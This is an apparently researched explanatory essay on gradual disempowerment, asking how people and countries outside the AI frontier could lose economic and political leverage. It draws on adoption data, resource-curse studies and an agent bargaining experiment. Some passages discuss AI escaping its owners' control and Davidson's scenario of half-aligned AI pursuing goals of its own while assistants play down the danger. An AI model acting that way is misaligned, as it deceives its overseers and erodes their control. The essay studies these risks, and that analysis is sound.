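# Preserving the influence of people and countries outside the AI frontier

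## Who is outside the AI frontier, and what influence could they lose?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the idea at a time when discussion of catastrophic risk from AI mostly dealt with people misusing AI, for instance to make a bioweapon, and AI systems abruptly seizing control. In the paper's scenario, companies, ministries and broadcasters hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, until very little depends on people. Nobody plans this outcome, and it doesn't require AI systems to rebel.

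AI is spreading unevenly, though the paper treats humanity as a single party. The AI frontier is the small number of developers, firms and states that build the most capable AI or are first to use it. Everyone else is outside it: people, firms, regions and countries that adopt AI late, use weaker AI, own none of it, or refuse it. If AI erodes human influence, they may lose theirs early, and to other people as well as to machines.

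### The argument, step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin with today's economies, governments and cultures, which mostly produce things that people want, though nothing guarantees it. The paper calls this match with what people want "alignment", a term AI researchers normally use for whether an AI system does what people intend.

On this account, two kinds of pressure keep institutions aligned. People apply explicit pressure when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Implicit pressure comes from institutions' dependence on people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably willing, whatever its rulers think of them. Even an autocracy needs some acquiescence. Markets work similarly. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truckers and baristas want wages, and the buyer can pay for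 it because somebody values the buyer's own work. The paper puts labor's share of US output at around 60 percent and consumer spending at around 70 percent, so people are both the workers and the buyers in most transactions.

AI weakens the implicit pressure first. Firms that keep humans in every decision become less competitive than firms that don't. Copying a trained model costs only the computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employing people also brings costs, such as minimum wages and social security contributions, that using AI mostly avoids. And when a skill looks likely to be automated, fewer people study it and fewer firms teach it, which makes its automation more likely.

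Explicit pressure, such as strikes and boycotts, weakens next. A strike threatens an employer less when AI can do the work, and a boycott by people with shrinking incomes costs a company little. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens represented. Political scientists make a similar claim about rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. The state may also use AI to shape what its citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organize. Citizens can lose influence in all these ways while elections continue.

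Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one institution also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion, and so earn more. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all, perhaps irreversibly, and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

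How convincing this argument is depends mainly on two claims. The first is that AI will replace people across nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to others. In support, the paper cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who described such "worker-replacing technological change" in 2018. If some work remains that AI cannot do, or that customers insist on getting from a human, some of the dependence on people will remain too.

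The other claim is that institutions' dependence on people has done more than law or moral conviction to keep them decent. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to their need for money and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. These examples are suggestive, but protest movements, foreign pressure and changing ideas may also have contributed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit pressure is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". That is true of humanity as a whole, but particular groups have lost their economic usefulness before, as in mining towns after the mine closed, and there are records of what happened to their influence.

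### Leverage and formal influence

A group's leverage over an institution is what the institution would lose if the group withheld its work, taxes, custom, military service or consent. When bus drivers strike, half the city's offices open late, so the council negotiates. If the buses were driverless, the drivers would still have their grievance, but the council would lose its reason to negotiate. Consent matters because governments rely more on cooperation than on force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi on taxation, which works largely because most people pay without coercion.

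Formal influence is influence that rules grant, such as votes, seats and legal rights. A parent's vote in a school board election counts the same whether the parent is a surgeon or out of work, and would still count the same if nobody ever needed the parent's labor again.

Formal influence and leverage don't correspond exactly to the paper's explicit and implicit pressures. A strike is an explicit act, often protected by law, but it involves both kinds of influence, since the legal right to strike is formal influence and the damage a strike does is leverage. A union can keep its full right to strike even after striking no longer achieves anything. Formal influence can last long after leverage is gone, as long as the people who could change or ignore the rules choose not to, but it is hard to explain why they would keep making that choice.

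Losing influence is also different from becoming poor. In *relative disempowerment*, people lose their share of influence while staying well off. For example, a retiree's few shares in a company may gain value every year while their voting power shrinks to almost nothing, because the company keeps issuing new shares to other investors. In *absolute disempowerment*, people lose the means to meet basic needs. A family in a booming region might be unable to pay its electricity bill because data center owners, who earn more from each kilowatt-hour, have bid up the price. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition over land, energy and raw materials. They also worry that supply chains for human necessities could deteriorate once humans do little of the spending.

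Relative disempowerment is the easier of the two to miss, since growth figures and living standards may look excellent. The paper draws a cultural parallel with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and connections between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever, but who are marginal within the states they live in. Relative disempowerment may also matter later, because people who are rich but have lost their influence are poorly placed to object if someone decides to stop sharing the wealth.

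### Four groups outside the frontier

**Countries without frontier developers** make up most of the world. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that only seven countries had models among the world's top 200. Computing power is even more concentrated. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the United States and China have roughly 86 percent of it. A country in this group keeps its laws, borders and seat at the United Nations, but it could lose leverage abroad. That leverage comes from what others want from it, such as workers, customers, minerals or diplomatic support, and AI could make its workers worth less to foreign firms. Its government could also lose tax revenue if spending that once paid local wages goes to an AI company overseas.

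**Late-adopting regions, firms and workers inside rich countries** have the same votes and courts as people at the frontier, and are often in the same country as its developers. But they could lose orders, wages and the local tax base, and with them the attention of politicians and employers who used to depend on the area.

**People without usable access** to AI include some who own a phone, because using AI also requires electricity, a stable connection, some digital skill and a language that the software handles well. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that nearly four billion people lacked the basics. It also found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where languages with little digital text predominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access. If public offices and employers come to expect applicants to use an AI assistant, these people could have trouble exercising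 rights they still formally hold.

**People who refuse AI**, for religious, ethical, professional or private reasons, could use it but don't. Refusing gives them some leverage, but only while enough people do it for a supplier to notice the lost business. Kulveit and colleagues expect refusing to become a greater disadvantage as more of culture passes through AI. They compare it to dealing with the legal system without a lawyer, which is allowed but rarely wise.

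Employers and officials who have not yet automated anything still need people, so being outside the frontier does not always speed up the loss of leverage. A clerk may have more leverage over a ministry that runs on paper than a clerk in Singapore has over a fully digital one. Meanwhile, a country that has automated little can lose leverage over foreign companies and governments as they automate their own work.

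### Using AI, using the best AI, owning AI

A country can have some kinds of access to AI and lack others. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced three indices, which measure where the leading models come from, the infrastructure to build and run AI, and how widely people use it. A slightly different division is more useful for questions of influence.

*Using AI* brings benefits such as a translated contract or a faster diagnosis. *Using the best AI* matters in a negotiation or dispute, where a tenant with a mediocre assistant may do badly against a landlord with an excellent one. *Owning AI*, whether the models, the data centers or shares in the companies, brings income and a say in the terms on which everybody else uses it. People who only use AI are customers, so the supplier can raise the price, change the model or withdraw the service, and the supplier's government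 can restrict exports.

Broad use of AI does not give a country ownership of it, and national figures show how much the two can differ. The United Arab Emirates leads the world in the share of people who use AI, while the United States, home to several of the leading developers, ranks 21st. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* quotes Microsoft's conclusion from late 2025 that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption.

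The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues, optimistically, that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models of their own, provided they adapt AI to local languages and institutions rather than only importing tools. This is sensible advice on growth, but it doesn't settle whether these countries would keep their influence. A country could follow it, become much richer, and still own nothing that those at the frontier would miss, which would be relative disempowerment on a national scale.

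### How wide the gap is

Microsoft publishes the most regular comparison of AI use across countries. In the second quarter of 2026, it found that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, one that produces text, images or other content on request. That was up from 17.8 percent in the first quarter, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news report. The rate was 28.8 percent in the Global North, roughly the wealthy industrial countries, and 16.2 percent in the Global South, which includes most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

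The US rate was 33.0 percent, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). 凤凰网 gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, but RYT9 and البيان's Arabic-language article *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) give 73.3 percent. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) gave 70.1 percent for the first quarter, so 73.3 percent is probably the correct figure for the second.

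These figures are estimates. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) starts from anonymized usage data from the company's own products and adjusts for differences between countries in operating systems, devices and internet access. The adjustments presumably matter most where Microsoft's software is scarce and people go online by phone, as in much of the Global South. The measure also counts a person who asked a chatbot one question in three months the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. It shows whether people use AI, but not how good their AI is or who owns it. It also can't distinguish people who refuse AI from people who cannot get it.

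The four most recent periods look like this. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on Microsoft's rates.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North's rate as a multiple of South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
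| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster in the South in proportional terms. Comparisons with 2025 are a little rough because the data switched from half-years to quarters, and a shorter window catches fewer occasional users. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly, then fast, then slowly again. If two groups follow the same curve but one starts later, the gap in percentage points will grow for years before the later group catches up. A growing gap at this stage could therefore reflect either a temporary lag or a permanent divide. Even if it is a lag, it is longer than a year, because use in the South in mid-2026 was still well below the North's level a year earlier.

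OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users are becoming more global and more diverse. This is consistent with Microsoft's finding that AI use rose less in the Global South than in the Global North, by 0.8 percentage points against 1.3. Microsoft's averages imply that about four in five working-age people live in the Global South, so even the smaller rise there would have supplied around two-thirds of the quarter's additional users. Most new AI users therefore live in poorer countries, although people in those countries are still much less likely to use AI.

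Some countries have caught up quickly. South Korea went from 30.7 percent in late 2025 to 40.6 percent by mid-2026, rising from 18th to 12th in Microsoft's ranking. Its government had set up a national AI strategy committee and announced $1.2 billion for AI education, and Microsoft also credits better AI performance in Asian languages. Thailand, at 13.4 percent, gained one point in the quarter. Income seems to matter most in poorer countries, since Microsoft found in 2025 that the gap widens sharply where output per person is below $20,000 a year.

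National averages don't show who is left out within a country. A 33 percent rate of AI use in the United States could mean that nearly all young graduates at large companies use AI and hardly any older workers at small ones do, or that use is spread evenly. The difference matters politically because if the non-users are also older, less educated, and concentrated in the same towns and small firms, a loss of leverage would fall on people who already have trouble being heard, and on whole communities at once. OpenAI's report of a more diverse user base suggests that some of these gaps are narrowing, but it covers only individual accounts, so it doesn't show whether small firms are keeping up with large ones.

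The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The panel also warned that the benefits will not be shared equitably unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and governance (Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke directly about influence, warning that governments and the public will be less and less able to shape what happens if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules (UN News, 2026). His remark is a political appeal, and the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

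### Whose work is exposed

Adoption figures show who is using AI, but leverage depends more on whose work AI can do. By that measure, rich countries look more exposed than poorer ones, even though they use AI more. Generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and over three times that share, or more than 13 percent, in rich countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). One reason is that chatbots can do office tasks such as drafting letters but not farm work such as harvesting cassava.

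If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, office workers in the countries that make frontier AI may be among the first to lose leverage over their employers. Most workers in poor countries would keep their leverage for longer, at least until robots become cheap.

In developing countries, however, the losses from AI may arrive before the gains, according to a background study for the same report by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) says the study covered 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* reports that exposure was highest in advanced economies, especially in clerical and professional jobs. The study, as quoted by Dawn, describes the problem in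 developing countries as "small buffer, big bottlenecks". Workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, so displacement can reach them quickly, while workers whom AI could make more productive often lack a reliable connection.

The small group of workers exposed to AI in poor countries includes people with internet-connected office jobs, such as call-center work and data entry, that serve customers abroad. These exports give poor countries some of their leverage over foreign companies, so a country can lose much of that leverage even if its national exposure figure is low. The World Bank says AI could let developing countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century" if governments move quickly to close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

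## Would institutions still serve people whose work they no longer need?

A government that pays for electricity, internet connections and schools usually gets something back, such as more tax revenue or another term in office. If AI generated most of the revenue, governments would lose part of that return. They might keep paying anyway, out of habit, legal obligation or decency, so the case for worrying about gradual disempowerment depends on how often they would stop.

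### Why rulers concede

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained many political concessions as responses to a threat. In their account, elites share money or power when refusing looks more expensive, usually because a refusal could end in revolt. Their models are elaborate, but one inequality captures much of the idea. Rulers grant a demand when

p × L + v > c

A group makes a demand, and c is what the rulers would give up by meeting it. The group's leverage, L, is what the rulers would lose if the group withheld its cooperation. The group may fail to withhold it, for instance if strikers drift back to work or the police arrest the organizers, so p is the chance that it succeeds. The penalty that votes and law impose on the rulers for refusing, such as a lost election or court-ordered damages, is v.

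Suppose, with invented numbers, that port and railway workers in a country without elections demand a pension that would cost the government 10. The government would lose 30 from a full strike, which the workers have an even chance of holding together. Its average loss from refusing is therefore 15, so it grants the pension. Later, AI takes over 80 percent of what the workers supply. The government would now lose only 6 from a strike, and its average loss from refusing falls to 3, so it denies the pension. In an otherwise identical country, elections and courts add 8 to the loss from refusing, bringing it to 11, and the workers keep their pension.

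| Situation (all numbers invented) | p | L | v | p × L + v | Demand costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, no elections | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 15 | Granted |
| AI replaces 80% of the work | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Refused |
| The same, with votes and courts | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | Granted |
| The same, with votes and courts, but surveillance makes strikes harder | 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 9.2 | Refused |

Workers can lose leverage for a while before they lose their pension. In the country without elections, the government keeps paying until AI has replaced a third of what the workers supply. At that point, the government's expected loss from refusing has fallen to 10, and paying the pension is no longer worthwhile. If the workers have votes and courts, the pension is safe until AI has replaced about 87 percent of what they supply. If AI replaces everything, the rules protect the workers only if the government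 would lose more by breaking the rules than by paying the pension.

The inequality leaves out goodwill. A government that wants its old people to live well will count part of the pension as a benefit, which makes c smaller. The inequality also treats v as fixed, although votes and court orders have force only because officials, police officers and soldiers carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and that a government can't safely mistreat the people its soldiers come from. If AI does the soldiers' work, p and v could both fall along with L.

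### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict what would happen if L fell for nearly everyone at once. The cause they have in mind is artificial general intelligence, AI that could do people's jobs better and more cheaply across the economy. They argue that states, companies and bureaucracies with this AI "will lose their incentives to invest in people".

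Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that institutions currently need people. A software company that can't find enough engineers offers high salaries, stock options and free laundry because losing an engineer to a competitor is costly. If an AI writes the software, the company no longer has that reason to offer any of these benefits.

Drago and Laine argue that a state that no longer profits from educated workers has little reason to fund schools, even though parents may well want human teachers. Parents without wages can't fund them either. This is their reply to the common objection that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Companies wouldn't need ordinary people as customers forever, since they could sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another and to governments. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income,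 but Drago and Laine expect competition to discourage this, because a state that did so might fall behind its rivals.

Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. They expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives an oil state a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs human clerks and soldiers. Drago and Laine concede that incentives don't fully determine what happens, since cultures and institutions change slowly, but they think incentives shape societies in the long run. One of their examples, from the historian Ian Morris, is that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, unlike the foragers before them, and that industrial states later found they needed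 educated workers and freer scientists.

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Many scholars of the Middle East use the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, which Ross explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001): foreigners pay the rent, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people work to produce it. AI may come to meet the third condition, employing few people for the income it earns, but it fits the first two badly. AI companies sell a great deal at home, and they are mostly private, so the money reaches the state only through taxes. A government in this position would still depend on the few companies that paid most of the taxes, and much of the leverage that citizens lost would pass to those companies.

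Most countries outside the AI frontier would face a different problem, because the income from AI would go to companies abroad. Their governments could become poorer, but they would still depend on taxes from their own citizens.

### Does oil make governments less accountable?

If the analogy holds, oil income should have weakened citizens' influence. Ross tested this with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Mineral exports had a similar association, but other commodities did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its export earnings go mostly to private sellers.

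Ross found at least limited support for several explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favors, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also afford larger security forces, which lowers p. And growth from oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracies. But scholars dispute the link between taxes and representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand an account of how governments used the money.

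Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so comparing them can mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with some data reaching back to 1800. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested a resource blessing.

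*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the result depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only larger producers count as oil states. Andersen and Ross think this is because governments began to receive more of the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or negotiated much better contracts.

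This timing is good evidence that governments with a large income of their own have less need to share power, which is the part of the theory that matters most for AI, but it doesn't end the dispute. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich Latin American countries have been more democratic on average than their peers. A decade after Haber and Menaldo, Smith and Waldner's review *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) found large differences between regions and substantial evidence against a political curse.

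Existing institutions may explain some of the variation. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries, after its oil discoveries peaked, with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no such peak. Levels of democracy ended up 8 percent lower on average than in the comparison mixes, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but Masi and Ricciuti also cite an earlier study by Kevin Tsui, in which larger oil discoveries slowed the transition to democracy but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic. Norway fits the same pattern. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it later built a public fund with the proceeds.

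All these democracies still needed their people, though. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the army and the rest of the economy. In the invented example's terms, oil might have lowered L from 30 to 20. Norway's success is encouraging evidence of what v can do when leverage falls by that much, but much weaker evidence about a country where leverage is close to zero.

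### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocracies with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog label the Equatorial Guinea figures infant mortality, which covers only the first year of life. If that label is right, the real gap is even wider.

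Oil revenue alone did not lead Oman's rulers to provide for their people. Sultan Said allocated 75 percent of the 1968 budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But left-wing rebels in the south wanted to bring down the monarchy, and by 1970 a second movement was organizing in the rest of the country. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing, and within days decided to provide schools and clinics. The number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

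Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern in worldwide data from 1950 onward. Some oil-rich states faced an organized mass movement that wanted to take over the central government. Over the next 15 years, their secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat, and access to health care and education was more equal. Separatist movements brought no consistent benefit, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The effect seems limited to left-wing movements, although there were few other movements to compare them with.

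The inequality accounts for this fairly well. Omanis had little leverage as workers or taxpayers, but together they could threaten to take the whole state from its ruler, which made L very large. Oil money also kept c low, because Qaboos could pay for schools without raising taxes or cutting the army. Defense and security still took 45 percent of a much larger budget in 1975.

Omanis received welfare and so escaped absolute disempowerment, but they gained little political influence. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money prefer welfare to representative institutions because welfare leaves them in control. Some writing on AI overlooks the possibility that people can have welfare without influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its health record.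 Readers who expect people who lose influence to be destitute could miss the loss in a country with good hospitals.

Drago and Laine know the Omani case but don't expect people in autocracies that run on AI to benefit in the same way, partly because a ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog provide evidence against this objection. Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the state kept providing generous services. One likely reason is that cutting an established program gives opponents something to rally around.

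It is harder to answer their objection that AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat in advance and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising, so p would fall almost to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dictators have also needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state. AI that followed a dictator's commands could end that need.

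*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rule largely by threatening people, and nobody can frighten an autonomous AI agent into confessing or complying. These states would also have more redundant and disaffected citizens. The prediction is plausible if AI escapes its owners' control. If AI stays obedient, a dictator would still face angry citizens but would need far fewer people to police them.

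### Would everyone lose power, or everyone but a few?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. But he doubts that all humans would lose power as a result, because if AI is obedient, someone still gives it orders. Davidson has also written about how a small group could use AI to seize power.

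Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the data centers, robots and companies, and that these owners are people. He sees no competitive pressure on them to give property to AI, since an investor can let an AI trade all day without supervision and still keep the proceeds. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Aligned AI could honestly warn them before they lost control, and they are few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

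Kulveit and colleagues had considered the concentration of power. They argued that even the powerful could be displaced, because AI would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. An owner who can't follow what a company does has only formal influence over it. Davidson's truthful AI adviser would solve that problem, so much of the disagreement is about how good alignment will be. Alignment could be good enough to prevent an AI rebellion but too poor for owners to trust every report they get.

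Davidson imagines a version of this middle case in which about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. The AI systems that give people the greatest advantage also pursue worthless goals of their own. People gradually persuade themselves that this is fine, and most choose assistants that play down the danger. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he suspects that such half-aligned AI would not last, because AI would itself be working on better alignment.

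An institution that needs neither the work nor the taxes of a region outside the AI frontier can refuse requests from people there, whether a few executives control the institution or no human does. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing if most people lose influence while a few owners keep it. He adds that markets and competition could produce this result without anyone planning it or seizing power.

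The remedies would depend on whether humans are still in charge. A small group of powerful people can lose an election or a lawsuit, and some of them may have relatives in the regions they no longer need. If no human is in charge, nobody can make a concession.

Davidson also suggests leaving much of the work on this problem for later. He argues that gradual disempowerment would be slow enough for people to understand it as it happened, with help from powerful AI, and that if everyone stood to lose, everyone would want to stop it. This is reasonable if everyone would lose power, but he considers that outcome unlikely. He thinks it more likely that a few people would gain power while most lost it, in which case those best able to stop the process would have the least reason to do so.

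A more hopeful reply is that AI could make generosity easier. If the economy grew enormously, the pension in the invented example might feel to the government like a burden of 2 instead of 10. The workers' remaining leverage, worth 3, would then be enough to keep it even without elections. Something similar happened in Oman, where oil money made schools affordable. But rulers may lose more by allowing free elections, or a local veto over new data centers, when there is more wealth to control. Abundance therefore protects better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment.

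Living on state payments also makes people more dependent on their government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments become the main distributors of wealth from AI, they will gain economic leverage over their citizens. The token tax paper, which proposes taxing the small units in which AI companies measure use, urges governments to pass such laws before they lose all incentive to do so. Acting early is consistent with the inequality, because a group that still has leverage can use it to obtain rules that will raise v later.

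*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restore the leverage people would lose if their work were no longer needed. Each citizen would receive a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold their keys much as workers can withhold labor, but this would give them leverage only as long as companies and governments couldn't get enough computing power without the keys.

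### Which figures would signal the change?

Labor's share of income, the most familiar measure, gradually falls toward zero in the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People may still be well off in that scenario if they own capital or receive payments from the state.

A decline would not by itself show that AI caused it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's 2015 finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from markups, the amounts companies charge above their costs. It also calls the evidence mixed on whether AI is already displacing workers across the economy.

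A fall in labor's share of income need not mean falling wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labor's share in twelve industrialized economies was above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that reduced the share could therefore raise pay, at least in a competitive economy. The paper also warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital that earns the rest of income. Labor's share is a guide to relative disempowerment, while wages after inflation are a better guide to absolute disempowerment. Neither measures leverage directly. Air traffic controllers, for example, can stop a country's flights even though they account for a tiny part of its payroll.

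Drago and Laine compare where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of state revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine put oil at about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and mining at about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues look like those of these two states. But Norway gets nearly as large a share of its revenue from oil as Congo does from mining, and its people live far better. The corporate share can also rise for ordinary reasons, such as a good year for profits or a cut in income tax.

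Drago and Laine's intelligence curse theory makes a more specific prediction, which is easier to test. It predicts that total government revenue will rise and companies will pay a growing share of it, but the state will spend less on educating each child. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes and its schools kept improving, that would be evidence against the theory.

Countries outside the AI frontier would show different warning signs, namely falling total tax revenue and a drop in what foreign companies spend on local workers. When a country's businesses buy AI from abroad, much of the profit may be recorded in another country, so corporate tax revenue could stay flat at home while income tax revenue shrinks.

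Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labor's and capital's, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would be more relevant but hard to collect. For example, a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would probably still be counted as a human decision-maker.

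Budgets may give very late warning that workers are losing leverage. In the invented example without elections, the workers lost almost a third of their leverage before the government changed anything. School and pension spending could likewise hold steady for years, then fall in the first budget after refusing workers' demands became cheaper than meeting them. A fall in the amount of output a strike can stop would be an earlier sign.

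## What happens when one side's AI is weaker than the other's?

People outside the AI frontier could come out worse in many dealings with others long before any employer or government stops needing them. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that may come from unequal access to agents, or from differences in the agents' quality and number.

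### Why an agent differs from a better tool

Sharp and colleagues use *availability* to mean whether someone can get and use an agent at all. People may lack access because of the usual barriers to using AI, such as poor language support, or because agents are too expensive or local rules forbid them.

*Quality* covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools it can use and how it behaves toward others. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most. An agent may understand the tax code perfectly, but if it can't log in to the tax office's website, its user still has to fill in the form.

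*Quantity* matters because agents can work in parallel. A supermarket chain could have a thousand agents search its supplier contracts for overcharges, while a small supplier has one agent to respond to all their claims. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, so poorer users may be able to compensate by running more of them. But nearly identical agents soon start repeating one another's work.

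A company with a better spreadsheet still needs people to use it, so the size of its staff limits how much it can benefit. AI agents loosen that limit. They can also bargain directly with each other, and when they do, a difference in their quality may directly affect the price. Some studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that this leveling effect would last once agents run whole tasks by themselves.

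Rich people have always had delegates, such as lawyers, brokers and accountants. AI has made it cheaper to get one, or a hundred, and that could help either side.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between AI agents with real goods, whereas most such experiments use imaginary ones. In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude buy and sell belongings for them for a week, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

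Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one version, an all-Opus market, led to real exchanges. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

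In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item brought in $2.68 more when Opus was selling it and cost $2.45 less when Opus was buying. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

These differences are averages, so they are better compared with the average price of $20.05 than with the median of $12 that Anthropic uses, which makes them look like a fifth or more of the price. Measured against the average price, the advantage was about 13 percent for sellers and 12 percent for buyers, which is still a lot to lose on every transaction.

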